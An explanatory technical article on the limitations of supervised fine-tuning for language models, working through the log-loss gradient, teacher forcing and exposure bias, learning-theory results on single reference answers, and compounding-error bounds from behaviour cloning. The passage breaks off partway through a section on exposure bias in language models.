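# Limitations of supervised fine-tuning for language models: single reference answers, exposure bias and the missing negative signal

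## How supervised fine-tuning trains a language model

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) further trains a large language model that has already learned to predict text from a very large corpus. The developer gives it prompts, each paired with a reference response to imitate, and training raises the probability that the model assigns to that response. When the prompts are questions or requests, practitioners also call this instruction tuning. The method is simple and comparatively inexpensive. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) writes that modern models trained on human feedback always go through SFT. Three long-standing criticisms of SFT stem from details of its loss function, the quantity that training tries to minimize.

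Language models work on tokens: words, pieces of words, digits and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary to come next. That is all it computes directly. To get the probability of a whole response, one multiplies. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_1, \dots, y_T$ for the tokens of the response, and $y_{<t}$ for the response tokens before position $t$. The prompt and $y_{<t}$ together make up the prefix on which the model predicts token $t$. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, define the probability of the response by the chain rule:

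$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. If the model gives the first token of a two-token response a probability of 0.5, and the second a probability of 0.4 given the first, the whole response has a probability of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

### Between pretraining and rewards

Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026), in *Controllable AI*, divide the training of language models into stages that run from the generic to the specific. The first and by far the largest is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token throughout a massive general corpus. This produces a base model, which is fluent and contains a great deal of knowledge but has no particular task. In Lambert's example, a base model asked for the capital of France may well continue with similar questions about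 Germany and Italy, since lists of questions occur in text. After SFT, the model replies, "The capital of France is Paris."

SFT makes this change with a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples. According to Amo Alonso and Pavone, it teaches the model little new ability, but brings out abilities learned in pretraining and gives them a format. Lambert holds a similar view of light training recipes but doubts that it applies to the compute-intensive ones now used for frontier models.

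The later stages replace fixed responses with judgements of quality. A reward is a number that measures how good a response is. It may come from a second model trained on people's preferences between responses, or from an automatic check such as running a test on code. Reinforcement learning samples responses from the model being trained and adjusts its parameters to increase the expected reward.

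Lambert's survey of published recipes shows that the balance between SFT and other training stages has shifted over the years. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 model that set the pattern, went through SFT on roughly 10,000 examples, followed by the training of a reward model and then reinforcement learning. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million SFT examples, most of them written by other models. DeepSeek R1 went through SFT twice: first on more than 100,000 reasoning samples, to give reinforcement learning a starting point, and again near the end on about 800,000 samples, many of them filtered outputs of the model after reinforcement learning. Some of the newest recipes, such as that of Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, start with a general SFT stage. Specialised copies of the model then go through more SFT and extensive reinforcement learning, and distillation (training a student model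 to imitate a teacher) merges them into one. SFT is therefore seldom the last stage, and the faults it leaves may not remain in the finished model. Lambert notes that later stages can make up for some noise in the SFT data.

### The loss

The loss function in SFT is the one used in pretraining, with one difference. Pretraining scores the model's prediction of every token, while SFT normally scores only the tokens of the response:

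$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

This is the log-loss for one example, and training minimises its average over the data. The logarithm turns the product in the chain rule into a sum, with one term for each reference token. The term is 0 if the model gave the token probability 1, about 0.69 if it gave 0.5, and about 4.6 if it gave 0.01. Minimising the sum makes the reference responses as probable as possible, which is called maximum likelihood estimation.

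Formatting and masking determine which parts of a conversation the loss covers. A formatting routine called the chat template first puts markers around the user's turn and the model's turn. One marker closes the response, so the model learns when to stop as well as what to write. The training code then masks the prompt, which means the model receives it as input but is not trained to predict what users write. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) describes a typical set-up, in which the code measures the length of the formatted prompt, excludes every position up to that point from the loss, and includes every position in the response. The response in that paper contains a block of reasoning before the final answer. Lambert adds that in conversations with several turns, some developers score all of the model's turns and others only the last.

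SFT trains the model by gradient descent. The computer takes a small batch of examples, works out how the loss would change with each parameter, and moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. These steps are typically 10 to 100 times smaller than in pretraining, because the model is already good and the data is narrow.

### Teacher forcing

Each term of the loss measures how well the model predicts the next token from a prefix, and the prefix always comes from the reference. Suppose each word in the answer about Paris is a token. At the first position, the model receives the prompt, and its target is "The". At the second, it receives the prompt and "The", and its target is "capital". If it gives nearly all its probability to "answer" instead, the loss at that position is high, but the input at the third position is still the prompt followed by "The capital". *Supervised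 Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (Shen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes the input as "reset to the ground truth", however wrong the prediction was.

This is called teacher forcing. It resembles an oral exam in which each question builds on the one before, and the examiner marks each answer and then gives the correct one before moving on. The name comes from *A Learning Algorithm for Continually Running Fully Recurrent Neural Networks* (Williams and Zipser, 1989). Recurrent networks carry an internal state from step to step, and teacher forcing originally meant replacing a unit's actual output with the desired value, the "teacher signal", in the network's next computation. Williams and Zipser described it as an interesting technique already in frequent use, according to a passage reproduced on the tutorial site Machine Learning Mastery.

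The main practical advantage of training on reference prefixes today is speed. The whole reference response is known before training begins, so a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, can process all positions in parallel, with each position drawing only on the tokens before it. A single pass through the network therefore yields the log-probabilities of all the tokens in a sequence, as *Self-Improving In-Context Learning* (2026) notes. The code is also short. In the implementation described in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026), the targets are the input tokens shifted by one place. A method that feeds the model its own tokens during training loses this speed, because each token must be sampled before the next one can be. *Parallel Scheduled Sampling* (2019) calls such training inherently sequential for that reason. A response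 of a thousand tokens would need roughly a thousand passes in a row instead of one.

Teacher forcing also makes training stable. A network that has learned little produces near-random tokens, and if those tokens become its next inputs, it has to learn from nonsense. Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015) tested this on image captioning in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*. Their network scored 28.8 with teacher forcing on BLEU-4, which measures how many short runs of words a caption shares with human captions. The same network scored 11.2 when it was always trained on its own previous tokens. On a second task, turning sentences into parse trees, the network trained on its own tokens often produced invalid trees. These results are limited evidence about SFT, because the network began from scratch, whereas SFT begins with a fluent model whose own text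 is mostly sensible. The targets also still came from the reference caption when the network had written something else, so inputs and targets no longer matched.

### Generation

When a trained model is in use, the prefix consists of tokens it has generated itself, because there is no reference answer to supply them. The model receives the prompt and produces a distribution over first tokens. The software picks one, usually by sampling, and appends it to the input. The model then produces a distribution over second tokens given the prompt and the first token, and the process repeats until the closing marker appears. Amo Alonso and Pavone describe this as a feedback loop, in which each pass through the network depends on what earlier passes have produced. Computer scientists call it autoregressive generation. Training fits $p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, where the prefix $y_{<t}$ comes from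 the reference answer. Generation uses the same function but draws from $p_\theta(\hat{y}_t \mid x, \hat{y}_{<t})$, where $\hat{y}$ denotes tokens that the model has generated.

Switching from reference prefixes to its own would make no difference for a perfect model. Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that, by the chain rule, a model whose next-token probabilities all match those of the data source will generate each response with the same probability as the source. Its own prefixes would then look just like the reference ones. Actual models don't match the source perfectly, and they sometimes generate prefixes that the training data would rarely or never contain.

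In 2015, Bengio and colleagues at Google described a "discrepancy" between how these models are trained and how they are used. They proposed to narrow it by scheduled sampling, which mixes some of the model's own tokens into the training prefixes. Later that year, *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) named the problem exposure bias, because during training the model is exposed only to the data and not to its own predictions. Both groups worried that one early mistake would lead to others. They were writing about small recurrent networks for tasks such as translation and captioning, but the term is now applied to language models many orders of magnitude larger. Shen and colleagues (2026) still list exposure bias among the basic flaws of SFT.

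### What one update does

The other two limitations are easiest to find in the gradient. Before it outputs probabilities, the model computes a raw score $z_j$ for each token $j$ in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Let $r$ be the reference token at some position. The loss there is

$$\ell = -\log p_r = -z_r + \log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

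Now differentiate with respect to a score. The second term gives $e^{z_j} / \sum_k e^{z_k}$, which is $p_j$ again. The first gives $-1$ if $j$ is the reference token and nothing otherwise. Hence

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_j} = p_j - \mathbf{1}[j = r]$$

where the last symbol is 1 for the reference token and 0 for all others. Ranzato and colleagues give the same expression, the model's prediction minus a vector with a single 1 at the target word. Gradient descent goes against the gradient, so the reference token's score gets an upward push of one minus its probability, and every other token's score gets a downward push equal to its own probability. The pushes add up to zero, and all of them fade as the reference token's probability approaches one.

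For example, a prompt might ask for a prime number between 10 and 20, with 13 as the reference response. We assume that each number is a single token and that the model divides its probability among five of them as follows. The last column gives the probabilities after one step in which each score changes by exactly the amount of its push.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability | Push on the score | Probability after the step |
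|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | yes | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0.14 |
| 13 (reference) | yes | 0.30 | +0.70 | 0.51 |
| 15 | no | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.16 |
| 17 | yes | 0.15 | −0.15 | 0.11 |
| 19 | yes | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.08 |

The update pushes down 11, which is prime and therefore a correct answer, by 0.20, and 15, which is not prime, by 0.25. It pushes 15 down more only because the model gave it a higher probability. If the two probabilities were swapped, it would push 11 down more. The formula does not take into account whether a token other than the reference would also have been correct.

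The update raises the chance of a correct answer from 0.75 to about 0.84, because 13 gains more than the other three primes lose. With enough repetition the model would output 13 every time, which answers the question correctly. But the combined probability of the other primes falls from 0.45 to about 0.32, and would keep falling. A real update moves the scores less neatly, because it changes parameters that serve every position and every prompt. The gradient on five scores doesn't show how training on this example would affect the model's response to, say, a request for a prime between 20 and 30. Much of the disagreement about SFT is over how the effects of training carry over to other prompts.

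Still, the example shows all three limitations. A single reference response contains no information about other good answers, so training on 13 takes probability away from 11, 17 and 19, which are also correct. SFT never trains the model on its own output. This model would begin its answer with 15 a quarter of the time, but every later prefix in this training example contains 13. SFT also cannot mark an answer as wrong, since 15 loses probability only because it is not the reference, and 11 loses probability for the same reason.

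## Theory: learning from one reference answer when many are correct

In the prime-number example, one training step on the reference 13 pushed down 11, which is also correct. Over a large enough dataset, pushes of this kind balance out. Suppose thousands of people had answered that prompt, and let $q_j$ be the share of them who wrote the number $j$. Each response of $j$ pushes its score up by $1 - p_j$, and each response with another number pushes it down by $p_j$. The average push is

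$$q_j(1 - p_j) - (1 - q_j)\,p_j = q_j - p_j$$

which is zero when the model's probability for $j$ equals the share of people who gave that answer. The same holds for whole responses. If $q(y \mid x)$ is the distribution of the responses that people write to prompt $x$, the expected log-loss on that prompt is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = H(q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p_\theta)$$

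The entropy $H(q)$ measures how varied people's responses are and does not depend on the model. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's distribution is from theirs. It is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, minimising the log-loss therefore produces a model that gives each answer as often as people do.

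This standard defence of SFT is correct but limited, because SFT datasets seldom contain thousands of responses to the same prompt. Dhanakshirur, Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026) note in *Entropy Regularization* that mathematics and coding problems typically come with one expert solution each. When a prompt has a single reference, the model minimises its loss on that prompt by giving the reference a probability of 1. It can learn about other good answers only from other prompts or from pretraining.

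### Two aims

How much this matters depends on what the model is for. One aim is to match the distribution of answers from the demonstrator, the person or model that wrote the references. A more modest aim is to produce one good answer to each prompt. In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that most uses of language models call only for the modest aim. For example, an International Mathematical Olympiad problem has an enormous number of correct solutions, counting differences in wording and punctuation, but a contestant needs only one for full marks.

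They also show that matching the demonstrator's distribution can be impossible even when giving a good answer is trivial. Suppose every prompt has two possible answers, both correct, so a learner can score 100% without any training data. The demonstrator has a fixed but arbitrary favourite on each of $2m$ equally likely prompts, and the learner sees $m$ examples. At least half of the prompts never appear in training, and the learner can only guess the favourite on those. For any learning method, there is some demonstrator whose distribution differs from the learner's by at least 1/4 on average, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

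Joshi and colleagues concede that the distribution of answers may matter where people disagree, but think a model should then describe the disagreement instead of sampling one side of it. The alternatives also matter for later training, which their argument doesn't cover. SFT usually comes before reinforcement learning, which can only reinforce responses that the model samples. A model that answers 13 every time meets the modest aim but gives reinforcement learning few alternatives to reinforce.

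### Assumptions about demonstrators and about rewards

Joshi and colleagues treat a whole response as a single choice, so their analysis does not cover how errors depend on the horizon, the number of tokens generated. The learner receives $m$ prompts drawn at random, each with one response from the demonstrator. A reward function assigns a score to every possible response, in the simplest case 1 for correct and 0 for wrong, but the learner never receives the scores. The learner must answer new prompts correctly almost as often as the demonstrator does.

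This requires an assumption that connects the training prompts to the new ones. The usual assumption is that the demonstrator's policy, a rule that gives a probability distribution over responses for every prompt, belongs to a finite class $\Pi$ that the learner knows. Joshi and colleagues instead assume that the learner knows a finite class $\mathcal{R}$ of reward functions, or marking rules, that contains the true one. The demonstrator may choose among the correct answers in any way.

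Maximum likelihood works well if the class of demonstrators is small. Suppose the demonstrator belongs to $\Pi$ and is always correct. Then with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the policy in $\Pi$ that makes the references most probable has an error rate of at most

$$\frac{6 \log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{m}$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies in the class. With a million candidate policies, 10,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is about 1%. With a million times as many candidates it is still under 2%, because the class size enters only through its logarithm. If the demonstrator sometimes errs, the learner may fall short of the demonstrator's accuracy by up to the square root of the same expression, which is about 10% in the case of a million candidates.

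The proof starts from a classical result that maximum likelihood brings the learned distribution $\hat\pi$ close to the demonstrator's distribution $\tilde\pi$ in squared Hellinger distance. For a single prompt, that distance is

$$\sum_y \left(\sqrt{\hat\pi(y)} - \sqrt{\tilde\pi(y)}\right)^2$$

A demonstrator who is always correct gives every wrong answer a probability of zero, so the term for a wrong answer $y$ is just $\hat\pi(y)$. These terms add up to the learner's chance of being wrong. Since the other terms can't be negative, the error rate is at most the squared distance. The learner gives good answers because it has learned to imitate the demonstrator. This is behaviour cloning, which means learning to act by predicting an expert's recorded actions.

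The weak point is the assumption that the demonstrator belongs to a small class of candidates. One candidate has to match how often the demonstrator gives each correct answer, down to the wording. For students' solutions to mathematics problems, that means modelling how particular students write, even though the learner only needs to know what makes a solution correct.

Joshi and colleagues prove that, when demonstrators are always correct, assuming a small reward class is weaker than assuming a small policy class. Any class of policies can be turned into a class of marking rules that is no larger, by making each rule accept exactly the answers its policy might give. But a single marking rule is compatible with many demonstrators. If it accepts two answers on each of 100 prompts, it is compatible with $3^{100}$ demonstrators who pick evenly from a nonempty subset of the accepted answers to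 each prompt, and with infinitely many if the proportions may vary.

### Where maximum likelihood fails

When only the class of marking rules is small, maximum likelihood still needs a class of policies to search. Joshi and colleagues try the two most natural choices.

The larger policy class contains every policy that always satisfies some rule in $\mathcal{R}$. Their Theorem 1 shows that maximizing likelihood over this class can fail even with two rules and two possible answers, 0 and 1. The strict rule accepts only 0 on every prompt, and the lenient rule accepts both answers. The strict rule is the true one, so every reference answer is 0. A policy that answers 0 on the training prompts and 1 everywhere else gives the training data a probability of 1, the maximum. This policy is in the class because it always satisfies the lenient rule. With 100 training examples and 10,000 equally likely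 prompts, it is correct at most 1% of the time.

Theorem 1 shows that *some* maximiser of the likelihood fails. The policy that answers 0 everywhere is also a maximiser, and it is always correct. Both policies have the same log-loss, so the outcome depends on which one the learner chooses. To choose the bad policy, the learner would have to memorise the training prompts and give the opposite answer on all others. A neural network trained on 100 prompts with the answer 0 would almost certainly answer 0 on the next one. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee that covers every maximiser, but it doesn't show what gradient descent will find.

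The smaller policy class has one policy per rule, and each policy picks uniformly at random from the answers its rule accepts. This class is no larger than the class of rules, but Theorem 2 shows that maximum likelihood can still fail. The construction has a single prompt. Rule A accepts the answer $y^*$ and nine others. Rule B accepts $y^*$ and ten others that A rejects. B is the true rule, and the demonstrator always answers $y^*$.

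| Policy | Accepted answers | Probability of each reference | Accuracy under rule B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even choice under A | 10 | 1/10 | 10% |
| Even choice under B | 11 | 1/11 | 100% |

Maximum likelihood picks A's policy because that policy spreads its probability over fewer answers. This time the likelihoods are not tied, and more data widens the gap. With 1,000 answers under A and 1,001 under B, the accuracy would fall to 0.1%.

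The failure comes from misspecification: no policy in the class matches the source of the data. The demonstrator always answers $y^*$, and neither of the two candidates does. A language model, by contrast, can give $y^*$ nearly all the probability, and the gradient of the log-loss moves it in that direction. Theorem 2 would matter for SFT if real models were unable to represent the habits of the people who write the references. Real models may well be unable to do so exactly, but we can't tell from the theorem whether this reduces accuracy.

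Dhanakshirur and colleagues constructed an example without a tie or misspecification. Each prompt has three possible answers, of which 1 and 2 are correct and 3 is wrong. The demonstrator's policy, which is in the class, gives 1 or 2 with equal probability. Every other policy in the class favours one of the correct answers on each prompt, giving it probability 5/8, the other correct answer 1/8 and the wrong answer 1/4. The class contains a policy for every possible combination of favoured answers. If no prompt occurs twice in the training data, one of these policies therefore favours the reference answer on every training prompt. It gives each reference a probability of 5/8, compared with 1/2 under the demonstrator's policy, so maximum likelihood picks a policy that is wrong a quarter of the time, however many examples there are. The guarantee for small classes of demonstrators doesn't apply,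 because this class is infinite.

A second reference per prompt would be enough to remove the problem. About half the time the two references would agree, and a policy that puts most of its probability on that answer would give the pair a probability of 5/8 × 5/8 = 25/64. When they differ, it would give the pair only 5/8 × 1/8 = 5/64. The demonstrator's policy gives 16/64 in both cases. Over one prompt of each type, the probabilities multiply to 125/4096 for the first policy and 256/4096 for the demonstrator's, so with many prompts maximum likelihood would select the demonstrator's policy.

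Dhanakshirur and colleagues propose a different remedy, which needs no extra data. They penalise the entropy of the model's predictions, so training favours models that concentrate probability on few answers. They prove that a version of this succeeds for classes like the one in their example, and report that it consistently improved accuracy on mathematics and coding benchmarks. The proof does not apply directly to language models, because it assumes that the demonstrator is one of the candidates and never gives a wrong answer, while a softmax gives every answer some probability. The penalty also moves the model further from the demonstrator's distribution, so it only makes sense when the goal is to produce one good answer.

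### A learner that weighs marking rules

Joshi and colleagues present a learner that does succeed when only the reward class is small. It resembles a method for imitation learning that Syed and Schapire published in 2007. The learner keeps a weight for every marking rule in $\mathcal{R}$, and all the weights start at 1. It then goes through the training examples once. For each example it does the following:

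1. It adds up, for every possible answer, the weights of the rules that accept it, and outputs the answer with the highest total.
2. It receives the reference, but nobody tells it whether its own answer was correct.
3. It sets the weight of every rule that rejects the reference to zero. It doubles the weight of every rule that accepts the reference but rejects the learner's own answer. Rules that accept both keep their weight.

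For example, there might be eight rules for the prime-number prompt, each with a weight of 1. The reference answer is 13, but five rules accept 15 and only four accept 13, so the learner answers 15.

| Rules that accept | Number of rules | Total weight before | Total weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 but not 13 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 13 but not 15 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

The total weight falls from 8 to 7. It can never rise, because the learner chose the answer with the most weight behind it, so the rules that accept only that answer weigh at least as much as the rules that accept only the reference. The update removes the first group's weight and adds an amount equal to the second group's weight.

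A bound on the number of mistakes follows in two lines. The true rule accepts every reference, so its weight never drops to zero, and it doubles each time the learner gives a wrong answer. After $M$ mistakes its weight is $2^M$, which can't be more than the total, and the total can't be more than its starting value $|\mathcal{R}|$. Hence

$$2^M \le |\mathcal{R}|, \qquad \text{so} \qquad M \le \log_2 |\mathcal{R}|$$

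With a million rules the learner makes at most 19 mistakes, even if an adversary picks the prompts and the references. The doubling is essential because a plain majority vote among the rules that fit the data so far can make a number of mistakes proportional to $|\mathcal{R}|$, which here could mean hundreds of thousands. Stopping the procedure after a randomly chosen number of training examples gives a policy for new prompts with an error rate of order $\log|\mathcal{R}|/m$. This has the same form as the guarantee for maximum likelihood, but with marking rules in place of demonstrators.

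Unlike SFT, this learner uses its own answers. It compares each one with the reference and gives more weight to the rules under which its own answer would have been a mistake. It never identifies the true rule, and doesn't need to. But the procedure takes far too much computation to run on a language model, because it needs a weight for every rule. If the rules are neural networks with $N$ parameters of 32 bits each, there can be as many as $2^{32N}$ of them. Joshi and colleagues leave a practical version as an open problem.

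Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold (2026) later extended the mistake bound to infinite classes in *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation*. They applied the weight update to an infinite list of candidate languages, where the learner has to keep producing new valid strings. The number of mistakes the learner makes grows with the logarithm of the true language's position in the list.

The result can fail if none of the rules is exactly right. Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David (2026) give an example with one prompt, three answers and three rules in *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers*. Each rule accepts a different pair of answers, and the set of correct answers can change from round to round. An adversary picks the reference at random, so it contains no useful information. Any learner must give some answer, say 1, at least a third of the time. The adversary can make 2 and 3 correct whenever the reference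 is either of them, and only 1 correct when the reference is 1. The rule that accepts 2 and 3 is then right in two thirds of the rounds. The learner's regret, meaning the number of mistakes it makes beyond that rule's, grows by at least one ninth of a mistake per round on average.

More feedback changes this result considerably:

| What the learner sees after each answer | Regret over $T$ rounds |
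|---|---|
| One correct answer | at least $T/9$ |
| One correct answer, and whether its own was correct | of order $\sqrt{T \log T}$ at most |
| All correct answers | at most $\log_2 3 \approx 1.6$ |

SFT provides only the feedback in the top row. A single bit per round about the learner's own answer is enough to shrink the average regret per round towards zero. The example shows that the logarithmic mistake bound depends on the true rule being in the class, although it is adversarial, and real annotators don't choose references to mislead the model.

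### Returning two answers

Demonstrators also make mistakes. Chakraborty and Ma (2026) study this case in *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations*. The training data still contains one response per prompt, but the learner may return $k$ answers to a new prompt and gets the reward of the best one. This measure is called pass@k. (Collecting several references per prompt for training is a separate idea, for which a law about variance appears with the experiments below.)

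Let $\varepsilon$ be the amount by which the learner's accuracy may fall short of the demonstrator's. The number of examples needed grows in the worst case as $1/\varepsilon^2$ if the learner sees one answer per prompt and the demonstrator's mistakes are unrestricted. With two or more answers per prompt, it grows only as $1/\varepsilon$. Halving $\varepsilon$ therefore takes four times as many examples with one answer per prompt, but only twice as many with two or more.

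Chakraborty and Ma explain the difference with a single prompt and two possible answers, $a$ and $b$, only one of which is correct. The demonstrator gives the correct answer with probability $1/2 + 2\varepsilon$, which is 52% of the time for $\varepsilon = 0.01$. Guessing is right half the time, which is $2\varepsilon$ below the demonstrator and not good enough, so the learner has to work out from the data which answer the demonstrator prefers.

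That takes many examples because the preference is so slight. Among $m$ responses, the expected number of correct ones exceeds $m/2$ by $2\varepsilon m$. Chance alone moves the count up or down by about $\sqrt{m}/2$, its standard deviation. For the excess to be twice the standard deviation, we need

$$2\varepsilon m \ge \sqrt{m}, \qquad \text{that is} \qquad m \ge \frac{1}{4\varepsilon^2}$$

This is 2,500 examples with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and 250,000 with $\varepsilon = 0.001$. A learner that may return two answers needs no data, because it can return both $a$ and $b$, and one of them is sure to be correct.

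In general, two answers don't remove the need for data, because there are other prompts and more than two possible answers. The remaining $1/\varepsilon$ comes from prompts missing from the training data. Chakraborty and Ma write that multiple responses "turn an estimation problem into a coverage problem." Their lower-bound proof uses rare prompts that each have probability $1/(2m)$, so a sample of $m$ examples misses any given one at least half the time. Each of these prompts has $2k$ equally plausible answers, and a learner that returns $k$ of them has at best an even chance of including the right one. Reducing the total probability of the missing prompts to $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ examples.

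The improvement from $1/\varepsilon^2$ to $1/\varepsilon$ disappears if the demonstrator is always correct, since one answer then already achieves $1/\varepsilon$. The comparison also favors the learner, which gets credit for the best of its $k$ answers, while the demonstrator has only one. Someone still has to pick out the correct answer. A test suite can do that for code, but a user who asks for medical advice gains little from two contradictory answers. When a checker is available, the result gives a reason to preserve alternatives during SFT, because returning the same answer twice doesn't help.

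### What the theory leaves out

None of these bounds is numerically useful for a real language model. A network with 7 billion parameters of 32 bits each belongs to a class of up to $2^{224{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ networks. With a million training examples, the guarantee for maximum likelihood would cap the error rate at about 930,000, but an error rate can't exceed 1. The bound for the weight-update learner is also uninformative at that size. The theorems show which assumptions matter and how errors scale with data, but not how often a fine-tuned model will be wrong.

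A large part of the gap is due to pretraining. The bounds treat all members of a class as equally plausible before the first example, while SFT starts from a model that has already been trained on a great deal of correct mathematics and working code. If that model gives 11, 17 and 19 a fair probability before fine-tuning, SFT doesn't need to teach them, only to avoid suppressing them. Joshi and colleagues list the role of pretraining among their open questions. Dhanakshirur and colleagues keep to policies instead of marking rules because pretraining supplies a policy. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) offers some theoretical support for optimism about pretraining. Coverage means roughly that the model gives good responses enough probability for later training or repeated sampling to find them. The paper proves that under maximum likelihood, coverage can improve with more data faster than the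 log-loss does. A model's log-loss on new text may therefore understate its coverage of good alternatives.

The theorems also concern exact minimisers of the loss, whereas SFT takes a limited number of small steps from the pretrained model and stops without reaching one. When many models fit the references equally well, as in Theorem 1, the starting point and the path of gradient descent determine which one training produces. In the example of Dhanakshirur and colleagues, the bad policy has the lowest loss, but training might stop long before the model has memorised a favourite answer for every prompt.

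Finally, the constructions in which maximum likelihood memorises its data let a policy treat each prompt independently, whereas a neural network uses the same parameters for all prompts. If the references are 13 for a prime between 10 and 20, 23 for one between 20 and 30, and 31 for one between 30 and 40, the easiest way for the network to fit them may be to represent what primes have in common. That would also raise the probability of 11 and 17, although neither is a reference. Shared parameters could equally spread an unwanted pattern, such as always giving a number that contains the digit 3, which fits all three references just as well. Which pattern the network learns depends on its design and the data, and can only be determined by experiment.

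## Theory: when errors compound in generated text

The guarantees for learning from single references treat a whole response as one choice. A language model makes a separate choice for every token, on a prefix made up of its earlier choices, and a popular argument holds that this makes long answers unreliable. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, put it forward in a 2023 talk. Suppose a model makes a mistake on 1% of tokens. The probability that a 200-token answer contains no mistake is then

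$$0.99^{200} \approx 0.13$$

and for 1,000 tokens it is about 0.004%.

The arithmetic is right, but it has little to do with exposure bias. Every token before the first mistake is correct, so the calculation uses only the error rate on correct prefixes, which teacher forcing directly trains the model to lower. It doesn't account for how the model behaves on a flawed prefix. The result depends on the error rate. At 0.01% instead of 1%, the chance of a flawless 200-token answer is 98%.

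The argument also assumes that the error rate is the same for all prompts. Suppose instead that the model makes no mistakes on nine prompts out of ten and gets 10% of tokens wrong on the tenth. The average error rate is still 1%, but 90% of the answers contain no mistakes.

Another assumption is that only one answer is acceptable, so every departure from it counts as a mistake. But when the prompt asks for a prime between 10 and 20, writing 17 instead of 13 does no harm. If one departure in 50 is harmful, harmful departures occur at 0.02% of tokens, and 96% of 200-token answers contain none. Exposure bias still matters, because a harmless departure may lead the model to a prefix that is not in the training data, and the model has to keep its error rate low from there.

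Finally, the argument assumes that mistakes are permanent, although models that reason at length often correct earlier steps. Suppose that at each token, a model that is on track has a 1% chance of going off track, and a model that is off track has a 20% chance of returning. Then even a very long answer ends on track with probability 0.20/(0.01 + 0.20), or about 95%.

### A bound that grows with the square of the length

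Researchers who trained robots and cars by behaviour cloning met the feedback problem before language models became large. Recordings of a careful driver contain few examples of recovering from the edge of the road, so a small steering error can lead to bigger ones. In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out how much these errors can compound. Foster, Block and Misra restate that analysis in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) and explain where it is too pessimistic.

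Suppose the learner makes a mistake with probability $\varepsilon$ at each of $T$ steps, as long as it is in a situation that the expert would also have reached. Before its first mistake it has done exactly what the expert would have done, so the first mistake falls on step $t$ with probability at most $\varepsilon$. In the worst case the learner never recovers, and loses one point for that step and one for each later step, $T - t + 1$ in total. The expected loss is at most

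$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon\,(T - t + 1) = \frac{\varepsilon\, T(T+1)}{2}$$

If $\varepsilon$ is only an average and the mistakes cluster at the start, the bound rises to $\varepsilon T^2$. With an error rate of 0.01% and 200 steps, the learner may lose about 2 points, compared with only 0.02 over 200 independent decisions. With 400 steps, it may lose about 8.

Ross and Bagnell found an environment with only three states in which the loss does grow in this way. Similarly, if a solution to a physics problem gets the mass wrong in its first line, every number after that is wrong. The square appears because each later line adds 1 to the loss. If the answer is graded only as a whole, the total loss can't exceed 1 and the bound shrinks to $\varepsilon T$, or 2% in the example with 200 steps. The power law gives almost the same result, since $1 - 0.9999^{200}$ is 1.98%.

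### Asking the expert about the learner's situations

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. As *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018) describes it, the procedure repeats these steps:

1. The learner acts, with the expert choosing some of the actions, and the software records every situation they reach.
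2. The expert labels each situation with the action that it would have taken there.
3. The learner trains on these labels together with the data from all previous rounds.

The training data then includes situations that result from the learner's own mistakes, along with the right way to continue from them.

How much this helps depends on how much loss a mistake adds if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Let $\mu$ be the largest such loss. Suppose the learner acts for some number of steps and then hands over to the expert. Delaying the handover by one step adds loss only if the learner makes a mistake at that step, and then it adds at most $\mu$. Over $T$ steps, the total added loss is at most $\mu \varepsilon T$, where $\varepsilon$ is now the error rate in situations that the learner itself reaches. With $\mu = 2$, an error rate of 0.01% and 200 steps, the bound is 0.04 points.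 If even the expert can't recover from a mistake, $\mu$ may be as large as $T$, and the bound again grows with the square of the length.

In tests by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, DAgger outperformed earlier methods at steering a car in the racing game Super Tux Kart and at playing Super Mario Bros. Ordinary SFT has no counterpart to the expert's labels in DAgger. To provide them, annotators would have to continue the model's half-written answers after each round of training.

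### Teacher forcing as behaviour cloning

Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, carried this analysis over to language models. The model is the policy, the prefix is the situation, and the next token is the action, whose only effect is to lengthen the prefix. They measure the model's error on a prefix $s$ by

$$\ell(s) = \mathbb{E}_{w \sim q(\cdot \mid s)}\left[\log \frac{q(w \mid s)}{p_\theta(w \mid s)}\right]$$

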